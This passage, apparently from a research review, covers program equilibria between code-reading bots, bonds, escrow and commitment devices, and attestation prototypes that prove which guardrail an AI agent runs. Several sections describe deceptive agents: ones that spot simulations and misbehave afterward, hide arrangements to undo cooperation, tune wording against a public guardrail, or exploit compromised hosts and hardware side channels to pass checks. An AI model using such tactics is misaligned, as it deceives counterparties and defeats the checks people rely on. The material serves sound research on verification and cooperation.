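3. Together, steps 1 and 2 establish that if *S* has a proof, the programs cooperate. But this is exactly what *S* means, so these steps are a proof of *S*.
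4. Since *S* has a proof and is true, the programs cooperate.

The argument has a finite length because it refers to itself instead of containing an endless series of smaller arguments. In 2019, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. For every *k* above some threshold, the proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy fits into *k* characters. Both programs find it, and each player gets 3. This is a program equilibrium, because a player who switches programs can never get 5 from DupocBot.

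Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with a program that isn't identical to it. Two DupocBots can cooperate even if they have different limits on proof length, and Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms.

The default action matters a great deal. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a large *k* defect against each other because a proof of defection is self-fulfilling, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider switching from CupodBot's policy to DupocBot's first.

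They also describe a program, CIMCIC, that looks for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". When CIMCIC reads an exact copy of itself, the two halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is easy. CIMCIC is also impossible to exploit and cooperates with DupocBot.

FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so they get 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

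The main practical consequence is that an honest agent has to be legible as well as cooperative. DupocBot defects unless it can verify within its limit that the other agent will cooperate, so it treats an honest agent whose code is too tangled to analyse the same way as a deceiver.

### Checking the theory by computer

Self-referential arguments like these are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language-model agents wrote most of it, but Lean's checker rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them. People still have to check that the basic definitions capture what the theory is about.

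Duclaux and colleagues found an error in the work of Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues had asked, as an easy exercise, what the program does against an unconditional cooperator, and answered that it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large *k* it defects against everyone. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, and an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true in logic. A proof that the program defects would therefore give it the proof that makes it defect, so Löb's theorem applies again.

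They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, so one would expect them to take opposite actions. The conjecture was hard to prove because the proof system might treat "cooperate" and "defect" differently, so a proof about one action could be longer than the matching proof about the other.

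Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. The swap turns one search into the other, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect despite a proof that it cooperates, which cannot happen in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

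This holds for every *k*, but only for proof systems with that symmetry. CupodBot cooperates in this match, but DupocBot cannot find a proof of it in time. An agent that cooperates by default can thus lose out to one that requires proof, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues' full table of outcomes covers twelve programs and settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved question in logic. Some programs cooperate in certain pairings only because their own search for a proof has failed. To verify that such a program will cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof that the search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof can be short enough for DupocBot to find. The same problem arises for PrudentBot when its search has a limit. Depending on the answer, PrudentBot either cooperates with both DupocBot and a copy of itself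 or defects against both.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. The obvious approach is to run the opponent's program, with one's own program as its input, and copy the result. But if two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld proposed a remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018):

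```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the other player's program:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the other program against this one
        and copy what it does
```

Here ε is a small probability, such as 1%. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations. At each step, the program being run cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain. The program simulating it copies this choice, and so does every program further up the chain. The chain ends with probability 1, so both players' programs cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average.

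The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the "previous move" happens in a simulation, so the players need to play only once.

If ε is too large, opponents can take advantage of the program. An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε, when the program cooperates outright, and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Cooperating would earn it 3, so it gains nothing by always defecting if ε is at most 1/2.

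Randomising can pay better. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* each time it runs, using fresh random numbers. The program may then simulate a run in which the opponent cooperates, and cooperate in return, while the opponent's real run defects. The program cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, so the opponent's average payoff is

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

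An opponent that always cooperates (*p* = 1) gets a payoff of 3. If ε is 1/2, an opponent that always defects also gets 3, but one that cooperates half the time gets 3.125. Full cooperation is the best reply only if the payoff is not falling as *p* reaches 1. The slope at *p* = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most 1/3.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld gives 2/3 for a version of the game where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and randomising has no advantage in that version. ε can be far smaller than either limit. When ε is 1%, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.04. A smaller ε makes the chain of simulations longer, which Filan considers wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a program could recognise a partner of the same type and skip most of the chain.

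Simulation treats programs that behave alike in the same way, even if their source code differs. It is also compatible with the proof-based methods. Oesterheld proved that ε-grounded FairBot, DupocBot and CIMCIC all cooperate with one another, as does a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of unconditional cooperation. DupocBot can prove that ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate if DupocBot does. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. CliqueBot defects against all of them. Honest agents can therefore use different methods, provided that none requires the other's source code to match its own.

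### What simulation can achieve

With three or more players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If it simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For a small ε this is nearly two, so the simulations multiply. The program could instead pick one opponent at random to simulate, but if player 2 defected in the simulation, the program could not distinguish cheating from punishment of player 3.

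Cooper and colleagues solve this by treating the simulations as earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is the number of rounds that have already taken place. If it is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, the program simulates all the programs in each earlier round, giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, and responds to what they did. Each removal lowers the count, so the simulations eventually end. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation.

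The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they all read the same random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That covers almost all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, and the programs' text does not have to be identical.

If each program has its own private random numbers, some of these payoffs can't be achieved. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates each hire a lawyer, the split is fair whatever the third does, and all three get 9.

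Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, and uses its random numbers so that all the simulations within another program's run show the same choice. Each of the other programs then detects the defection independently, with a probability of only three quarters. Both hire a lawyer only nine times out of 16, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both payoffs are higher than the 10 it would get if all three cooperated, so cooperation among all three is not an equilibrium of these programs.

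Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly how much such programs can achieve is still unknown. Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do.

### Objections and replies

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, whereas a modern AI agent relies on a neural network with billions of parameters. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld also asked which real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan suggested that the proofs represent well-founded beliefs, but was unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

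The theory allows for some uncertainty. Critch and colleagues consider programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if they find one, cooperate with probability *q* themselves. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 95%. But each program still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating, which is also hard to provide for a large network.

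Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but it requires a runnable copy of the other agent and a faithful imitation of the situation it will face. In the theory, a program's only inputs are the other programs and some random numbers. A real agent may also know the time, read the web and remember earlier messages. It could use these clues to recognise a simulation, behave well during it, and then misbehave in the real interaction.

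A more practical reply is that each agent could submit a small negotiating program, perhaps one it wrote itself, and give it the final say over one deal. The other side would then only have to inspect that program, which can be simple enough to analyse, instead of the agent's network. The search for a proof can also be fast. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, whereas trying texts in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer.

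A negotiating program can guarantee only the decisions it makes itself. It can release the buyer's $100 when a delivery passes a test. But if the seller's neural network does the work, the network can still do it badly in ways the test misses.

Before submitting DupocBot, an agent could also start a second program that will reverse the payment, or pay another agent to reverse it. The proof that DupocBot cooperates would still be valid, but cooperating would no longer have the consequences the other player expects. Inspectors can check the agent's other accounts and agreements, but they will find it hard to establish that no hidden arrangement exists. The players can also restrict themselves to deals that outsiders cannot undo, for example by having a neutral system hold the money until both programs have run.

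Showing a program proves nothing if a different one makes the decision. A deceiver could display DupocBot but run a program that always defects. The theory assumes that agents run the programs they show, so in practice they need another way to prove it. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, let everyone see which code is in force. Some processors can also sign a statement of which code they ran.

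Revealing its source code can put even an honest agent at a disadvantage. Oesterheld told Filan that the owners of programs that compete on stock markets do not want to reveal how they work, because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. In the $100 market, a seller that could read in the buyer's program that the service was worth $150 to the buyer would ask for $149. An agent can reduce this problem by negotiating through a separate program that contains the terms of a deal but not the reasons for them. Agents might also reveal only part of their code, which Duclaux and colleagues model as partial transparency.

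Critch and colleagues argue that openness is less demanding than it seems, because even an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a one-off game requires players to have good reason to believe that the others will follow particular strategies. Whatever gives them that confidence could often also let them reveal commitments and so reach a better outcome. The argument is stronger for institutions with published rules than for two agents that have just met online, because those agents may have no such source of confidence.

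### What a readable program proves

If these assumptions hold, the players can know what each program will do in a particular game with specified actions and payoffs. This may be enough for a buyer that wants to make one purchase, but it does not show that the agent behind the program is honest.

A deceiver has the same reason to submit DupocBot as an honest agent does, because in a program equilibrium neither player can raise its own payoff by switching programs. Other agents therefore can't tell the two apart by the program they submit. This does no harm within the game, because the program cooperates whoever submitted it, but in the next game the deceiver can submit a different program or refuse to submit one.

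Proven cooperation with one partner also does not imply good conduct towards others. PrudentBot, for example, provably cooperates with FairBot, which would otherwise defect in return, but provably defects against a program that always cooperates. Anyone can see this by reading PrudentBot's few lines. Others could learn an agent's disposition in the same way only by reading the program that governs all its decisions, including those in situations nobody has specified. For today's AI agents, that program is largely the neural network that the small negotiating program was meant to replace.

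## Theory of commitment: bonds, escrow and limits on later choices

An agent that cannot prove its character can still change its situation so that cheating is impossible or unprofitable. Anything that does this is a commitment device. Examples include programs that others can read, as well as deposits and contracts, which work even when nobody can read the agent's code.

### The power to bind oneself

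The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, as long as the sacrifice is irreversible and the other side can see it. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" isn't credible, because he would still gain by paying $17,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

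A promise is a commitment to the other party in the deal. Schelling points out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, without which they could not borrow money or sign contracts. People who cannot bind themselves lose deals that both sides want. A kidnapper may wish to free a victim who would gladly promise silence, but the victim has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him if he talked. Similarly, an honest seller in the $100 market needs to put something at risk before a buyer can rely on its promise.

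### The commitment folk theorem

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no commitment by a single player leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player is bound to cooperate, the other still does better by defecting, which gives a payoff of 5. For both to cooperate, each player's commitment has to depend on the other's.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper solves this by making each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device, instead of to the action that device produces, so that every pair of devices has a definite result.

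They illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, or do without a lawyer. Two flexible lawyers are an equilibrium for the same reason as two CliqueBots, even though neither spouse has to commit. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer or appears alone faces an aggressive opponent.

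Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, voluntary commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem for programs, because the players can also coordinate their random choices. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. When the players randomise independently, their best equal average payoff is 3.125, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each an average of 5.

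The devices can toss the coin without a referee. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines who fights. If one player picks its number at random, the result is fair whatever the other submits. If a player refuses the lottery, its opponent fights, and the player who refused receives a payoff of at most 2.

Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not exist in natural form. The players also have to choose among many possible agreements. Cheap talk helps here, because two parties who both want a binding contract can discuss which one to sign. The devices must also recognise each other, which is harder to achieve. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

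### How large a bond has to be

A bond requires less openness. The seller deposits money and forfeits it if a check finds cheating. Unlike a flat fee, a bond costs a dishonest seller more than an honest one, because the honest seller usually gets the money back.

Suppose every seller in the $100 market deposits *B* dollars before a sale. A check after the sale catches a cheat with probability *q* and wrongly convicts an honest seller with probability *f*. A convicted seller keeps the payment but loses the bond. A deceiver that cheats expects to gain 100 − *qB* dollars, so it expects no profit if *B* is at least 100/*q*. An honest seller expects to gain 30 − *fB* dollars, so it stays in the market if *B* is at most 30/*f*.

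| Cheats caught (*q*) | Honest sellers convicted (*f*) | Smallest bond that deters cheats | Largest bond honest sellers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | $125 | $600 |
| 10% | 5% | $1,000 | $600 |
| 10% | 1% | $1,000 | $3,000 |

With the check in the top row, any bond from $125 to $600 works. If the check catches only 10% of cheats and convicts 5% of honest sellers, no bond of any size works, because any bond large enough to deter cheats would also drive out honest sellers. A workable bond exists only if the check is at least three and a third times as likely to convict a cheat as an honest seller.

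Honest sellers do best with the smallest bond that works. With a $125 bond, wrongful convictions cost them an average of $6.25 per sale, leaving a profit of $23.75. With a $600 bond, wrongful convictions take the whole profit. If forfeited bonds go to the buyer, a buyer could gain $125 by complaining about good service, which would raise *f*.

Bonds can deter a patient deceiver that flat fees would not. For the contract on which an honest agent earns $500 and a deceiver could steal $5,000, if the check is as accurate as in the top row, any bond from $6,250 to $10,000 deters the deceiver and is still worth posting for the honest agent. Years of good conduct do not weaken the deterrent, as long as the bond grows with the stakes. A bond also works for a seller with no history, and a deceiver that returns under a new name has to deposit the money again.

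The seller must be able to afford the deposit, though. An honest agent with $90 cannot deposit $125, and one that takes on 20 jobs at once needs $2,500. A dishonest agent with enough money can make these deposits. Schelling similarly notes that a contractor with no assets may lose work because suing him would recover nothing. A poor agent could ask a lender to provide the bond, but the lender would then have to judge whether the agent was honest.

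A bond also has to be held for long enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could deposit resources to back a promise of restraint as it develops powerful AI. If the deposit were returned on a fixed schedule, the country could wait until it had recovered everything and then break the promise. A seller's bond likewise has to be held until hidden faults have had time to appear. Any politically feasible US deposit might also be small compared with the expected gains from powerful AI, and a country with such AI might be able to steal the deposit back.

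Parties without a bond can split a large exchange into steps, as Schelling suggests, so that neither side risks more than one step at a time. Suppose the $100 service consists of ten parts, each of which costs the seller $7 and is worth $15 to the buyer, who pays $10 for each in advance. A deceiver that disappears with the first payment gets only $10. It does better to deliver nine parts and cheat on the tenth, which earns it $37. The buyer still gains $35 overall, instead of losing $100. But a buyer that was certain of being cheated at the end would refuse to pay for the last part. The deceiver would then have reason to cheat on the ninth, and so on back to the start. Splitting therefore works best when the seller might be honest or the end is uncertain, and when a half-finished job is worth something.

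### Escrow and smart contracts

In escrow, a neutral party holds the buyer's payment until the service passes a check. If the check catches 80% of cheats and wrongly fails 5% of honest sellers, a deceiver expects $20 for doing nothing, and an honest seller expects $25 after its costs. Escrow alone does not keep the deceiver out, because a deceiver loses nothing if caught. But a bond of $25 is now enough, since the $100 held in escrow replaces the first $100 of the bond. A poor seller therefore needs less money in advance, although it must also do $70 of work before it is paid.

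Both parties have to trust whoever holds the money. Schelling warns that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Among software agents, the third party might even be a second account run by the seller. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) argues that checking identities is not a practical defence against collusion, because agents can take on false identities more easily than people can.

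A smart contract can replace the person who holds the money with a program on a blockchain. Once the parties have deposited their money, the program pays it out under fixed conditions, which neither party can change alone unless the contract allows it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* distinguishes two ways of making such commitment devices reliable. One is to require a cryptographic proof that a step was carried out correctly. The other is to assume that it was, monitor for cheating, and punish anyone who cheated. Like a bond, punishment depends on the accuracy of the check. Cryptographic proof avoids that problem but only covers facts that a computation can establish.

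A contract can verify that a payment arrived on its own blockchain, but not that a parcel was delivered or that a translation is good. For those it needs a source of outside data, called an oracle, which the buyer has to trust instead of the seller. If the oracle is wrong, the contract automatically pays the wrong party. When $5,000 depends on the oracle's report, a dishonest seller has reason to offer almost that much for a false one. Several independent oracles are harder to bribe, but they may all rely on the same faulty source.

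Some promises produce no observable result for an oracle to report. Schelling's examples include a teacher who agrees to keep his political opinions out of class and a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot. The parties have to make the reward depend on something visible, such as who wins the election.

Binding promises can also be mistakes. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp was recently blamed for its bankruptcy. Even an honest agent that misjudges its costs may be unable to withdraw a promise it has locked into a smart contract.

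### Revealing information on conditions

Sometimes an agent could prove its claim, but doing so would leave it vulnerable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, and each rejects any smaller share. Country 1 can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain, or it can offer 0.2. The low offer leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer if the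 chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds. A strong country 2 then rejects the offer and fights, although both would have done better if country 2 had taken 0.7 and country 1 had taken 0.3.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 keeps them out and the war goes ahead. A conditional device solves this by revealing the army only if country 1's device is already bound to accept the agreed split and not to attack the weak point.

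DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every player, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. In their model, players can withhold information but cannot fake it. If a player deviates, part of its punishment is that the devices tell it nothing about the others' private information.

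They also built a version from programs that, like ε-grounded FairBot, simulate each other. If each program cooperates 1% of the time without checking, a cheat gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

A program that others can read may contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but report only what their devices have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that the AI systems of 2023 were not transparent enough for this, and that networks trained by different developers may not be able to interpret each other's commitments.

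### Committing to forget

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines what agents could gain if they could forget chosen information and show others that they had forgotten it. People cannot do this, but a software agent could if secure hardware controlled its memory and showed that no copy of the information remained. For example, the hardware could run a copy of the agent, let it read the information, and then delete that copy.

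One application is the sale of information. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in such sales: a buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but after inspecting it no longer needs to buy it. To avoid this, the buyer can deposit the price in escrow and read the information. It then either releases the payment and keeps the information, or forgets the information and gets its deposit back. This lets an honest seller show that its information is good without giving it away.

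Forgetting can also benefit the agent that forgets. Suppose a shop offers the same customer one pill a day for two days, and the pills cost the shop nothing. A pill is worth the same amount to the customer on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 again if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the pill is worth at least 0.6. The shop earns 0.9 from each of the 40% of customers who buy twice and 0.3 from each of the 30% who wait, an average of 0.45 per customer. A shop that visibly forgets its customers charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 per customer, because nobody has a reason to delay buying.

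The arrangement depends on the hardware. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. Until the agent forgets what it learned, the system must also prevent it from passing that information on.

### Being honest and being unable to cheat

Commitment devices make agents more likely to behave honestly without making them honest. In the $100 market with the more accurate check, a $125 bond reduces a deceiver's expected gain from cheating to zero. But a deceiver that can do the work can stay in the market and serve the buyer properly, earning the same $23.75 as an honest seller. Once the bond exceeds about $93, this pays better than cheating.

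A dishonest agent that has posted a bond serves the buyer as well as an honest one if the contract covers everything the buyer cares about, the check detects cheating, and the bond exceeds what the agent could gain by cheating.

An agent's honesty matters when any of these conditions fails. Suppose the seller also promises to keep the buyer's customer list private, but a rival would pay $3,000 for it and nobody could trace a leak. Because the seller would almost never be caught, no bond makes the promise credible. The list stays private only if the seller is honest enough to keep the promise anyway.

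Delivering under a bond also does not show that an agent can be trusted without one, because honest and deceptive agents both deliver when they have $125 at stake. A buyer that wants to learn whether an agent is honest has to give it some opportunity to cheat, and accept the risk.

### The same devices make threats credible

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats commitment as ethically neutral and warns of an arms race in which AI assistants compete to bind themselves. Its example is two drivers heading towards each other. If one throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, but if both do, they crash. Schelling's house sale can fail in the same way if the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller to accepting no less than $19,000.

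Ellsberg (1968) explains in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out is costly. Suppose an attacker can destroy data worth $1,000 to a victim, at a cost of $50 to itself, and demands $500. If the victim refuses, the attacker would only lose money by going ahead, so the victim can ignore the threat. But the attacker could deposit $60 in a smart contract that returns the money only if the victim pays or the data disappears. After a refusal, attacking would then cost the attacker $50 and backing down would cost it $60, so the victim should expect the attack and does best to pay.

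Credible commitments can cause harm. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring them. They also warn that automatic threats remove people from the decision, which could be disastrous if a warning system on a nuclear submarine raised a false alarm. Commitments can harm outsiders even without a threat. Kalai and colleagues point out that when shops promise to match each other's prices, they may all do best by charging the monopoly price.

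*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* replies that promises should be easier to verify than threats. Checking a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat does not want to help. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The essay makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats better than complex trades. The attacker's $60 contract is such a device, since anyone can read it. But it needs an oracle to report that the data is gone, and respectable oracles could refuse. The essay also expresses the hope that agents that build a shared system for verifying commitments would bar its use for extortion.

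Victims can commit too. A company could deposit $600 that it loses if it ever pays a ransom. Paying a $500 ransom would then cost it $1,100 to save data worth $1,000, so it would refuse, and an attacker that knew this would have no reason to make the threat. As Schelling stresses, the attacker has to see such a defence before committing itself. Otherwise, the company loses its data and the attacker gains nothing.

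Forgetting can also protect victims from extortion. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills business owners who offer it too little, so that later victims will pay more. If all the owners visibly forget what happened before, killing one no longer frightens the rest, and the gang does better to accept small payments. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, because killing that owner would still frighten the others.

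*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instead aims to make threats less harmful. The owner gives an agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, that draws threats away from anything the owner values. For example, the agent might treat the destruction of a worthless digital token as seriously as the loss of the owner's data. If an attacker threatens the token and then destroys it, the owner loses nothing that matters. The paper presents four ways to build such goals into language-model agents and warns that doing so must not change how the agents behave in other situations. Extortion can still be profitable, because an agent that takes the token seriously may pay to protect it.

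## Prototypes that prove which software an agent is running

Other agents can trust a negotiating program such as DupocBot, or an agent that promises to forget a secret, only if they know which program is running. Remote attestation can prove this with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor where the machine's owner cannot alter the running code.

### How remote attestation works

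The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to find out whether they have the same file.

Suppose a buyer's agent wants proof that a seller's published program calculated a quote:

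1. The seller's machine loads the program into the trusted execution environment, and the hardware hashes it. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program reads the buyer's request and calculates the quote. It then hashes the request and the quote together, which ties the proof to this particular exchange.
3. The hardware puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a secret key that the seller cannot read. A chain of certificates links the key to the company that made the hardware or runs the cloud service.
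4. The buyer checks the signature with the company's public key. It compares the measurement with the hash it gets from the published program, and the second hash with its own hash of the request it sent and the quote it received.

Each of the buyer's checks blocks a different trick. A deceiver without the hardware could write a similar document but not sign it. One that ran a dishonest program on genuine hardware would have a valid signature but the wrong measurement. If it ran the right program and then changed the quote, the second hash would not match. The buyer should also include a new random number in its request so that the seller can't reuse an old proof for an identical request.

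### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. Developers often advertise one, but users of an online agent cannot see whether it is running. Developers may also want to keep the agent's instructions private.

The system therefore splits the software in two. A public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, starts first inside the trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. The agent can reach its language model only through the wrapper, which intercepts every input, tool call and reply and applies the guardrail to each. Users can verify the wrapper without learning anything about the agent inside it.

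Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on Amazon's cloud with GPT-5.1 as the language model. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web. They also put the agent on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask it to attest its answers.

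They then simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification detected every attempt. The buyer's three checks are meant to catch these changes, so the trials show that the implementation works as designed, but they did not include attacks on the hardware.

Running inside the trusted execution environment made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower. A typical reply to one set of questions took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the proof added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. That is about 18.5 times as much, but only about $4.40 more a day. The price is higher mainly because the whole guardrail and its supporting software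 have to fit in memory.

Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof that the guardrail ran as a proof of safety. In their trials, the guardrail Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test wording on a private copy until something gets through. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the private agent run commands that switch the guardrail off, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only text instructions, not executable code.

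The prototype's implementation leaves two further gaps. The language model ran on an outside company's servers, so the proof covers which service the wrapper called but not which model answered. In the Telegram version, the signed hash covered the agent's reply but not the user's question, so a developer could pass off a short attested reply, such as "yes", as the answer to a different question.

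### Kernel and context

A buyer that relies on an attestation has to trust both the checking mechanism, or kernel, and its context. The kernel here consists of the hardware, its signing key and the mathematics of the signature. The context is everything else that must be true for a successful check to establish what the buyer wants to know. The tampering trials tested the kernel of Proof-of-Guardrail, while the warning about safety applies to its context. Engineers can test and repair a kernel, but even a perfect one would not stop a guardrail from missing 46% of unsafe messages.

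The kernel has to be independent of the agent it checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for organisations whose agents work together. An organisation records each agent's approved model, tools and a hash of its instructions in the agent's digital identity. The agent sends a signed report of what it is running with every request, and the receiving organisation compares the report with that record.

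In a simulation, Nguyen and Husain replaced an agent's model with another one. Checking which model was running raised the share of these attacks that were stopped from zero to 100%. Without the check, the attacks went unnoticed because the replacement did its job normally and nothing in the conversation revealed the change. When an attacker had rewritten the agent's instructions, checking them raised the share of stopped attacks from 27% to 100%. But in the released software, these checks rely on reports from the computer that hosts the agent. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the system cannot detect false reports from a compromised host. This is a serious limit because a deceiver usually controls its own host. Secure hardware is meant to prevent the deceiver from controlling the report.

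Physical attacks undermine that separation. Trusted execution environments encrypt their memory so that somebody who opens the machine should find nothing useful. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) depends on this protection but cites researchers who got around similar defences by observing side effects of a computation, or by making two memory addresses refer to the same place. An attacker who can change the memory after the hardware has measured it can run a different program while the measurement still matches the original. An attacker who extracts the signing key can sign a proof for a program that never ran, and that proof will pass every check the buyer makes.

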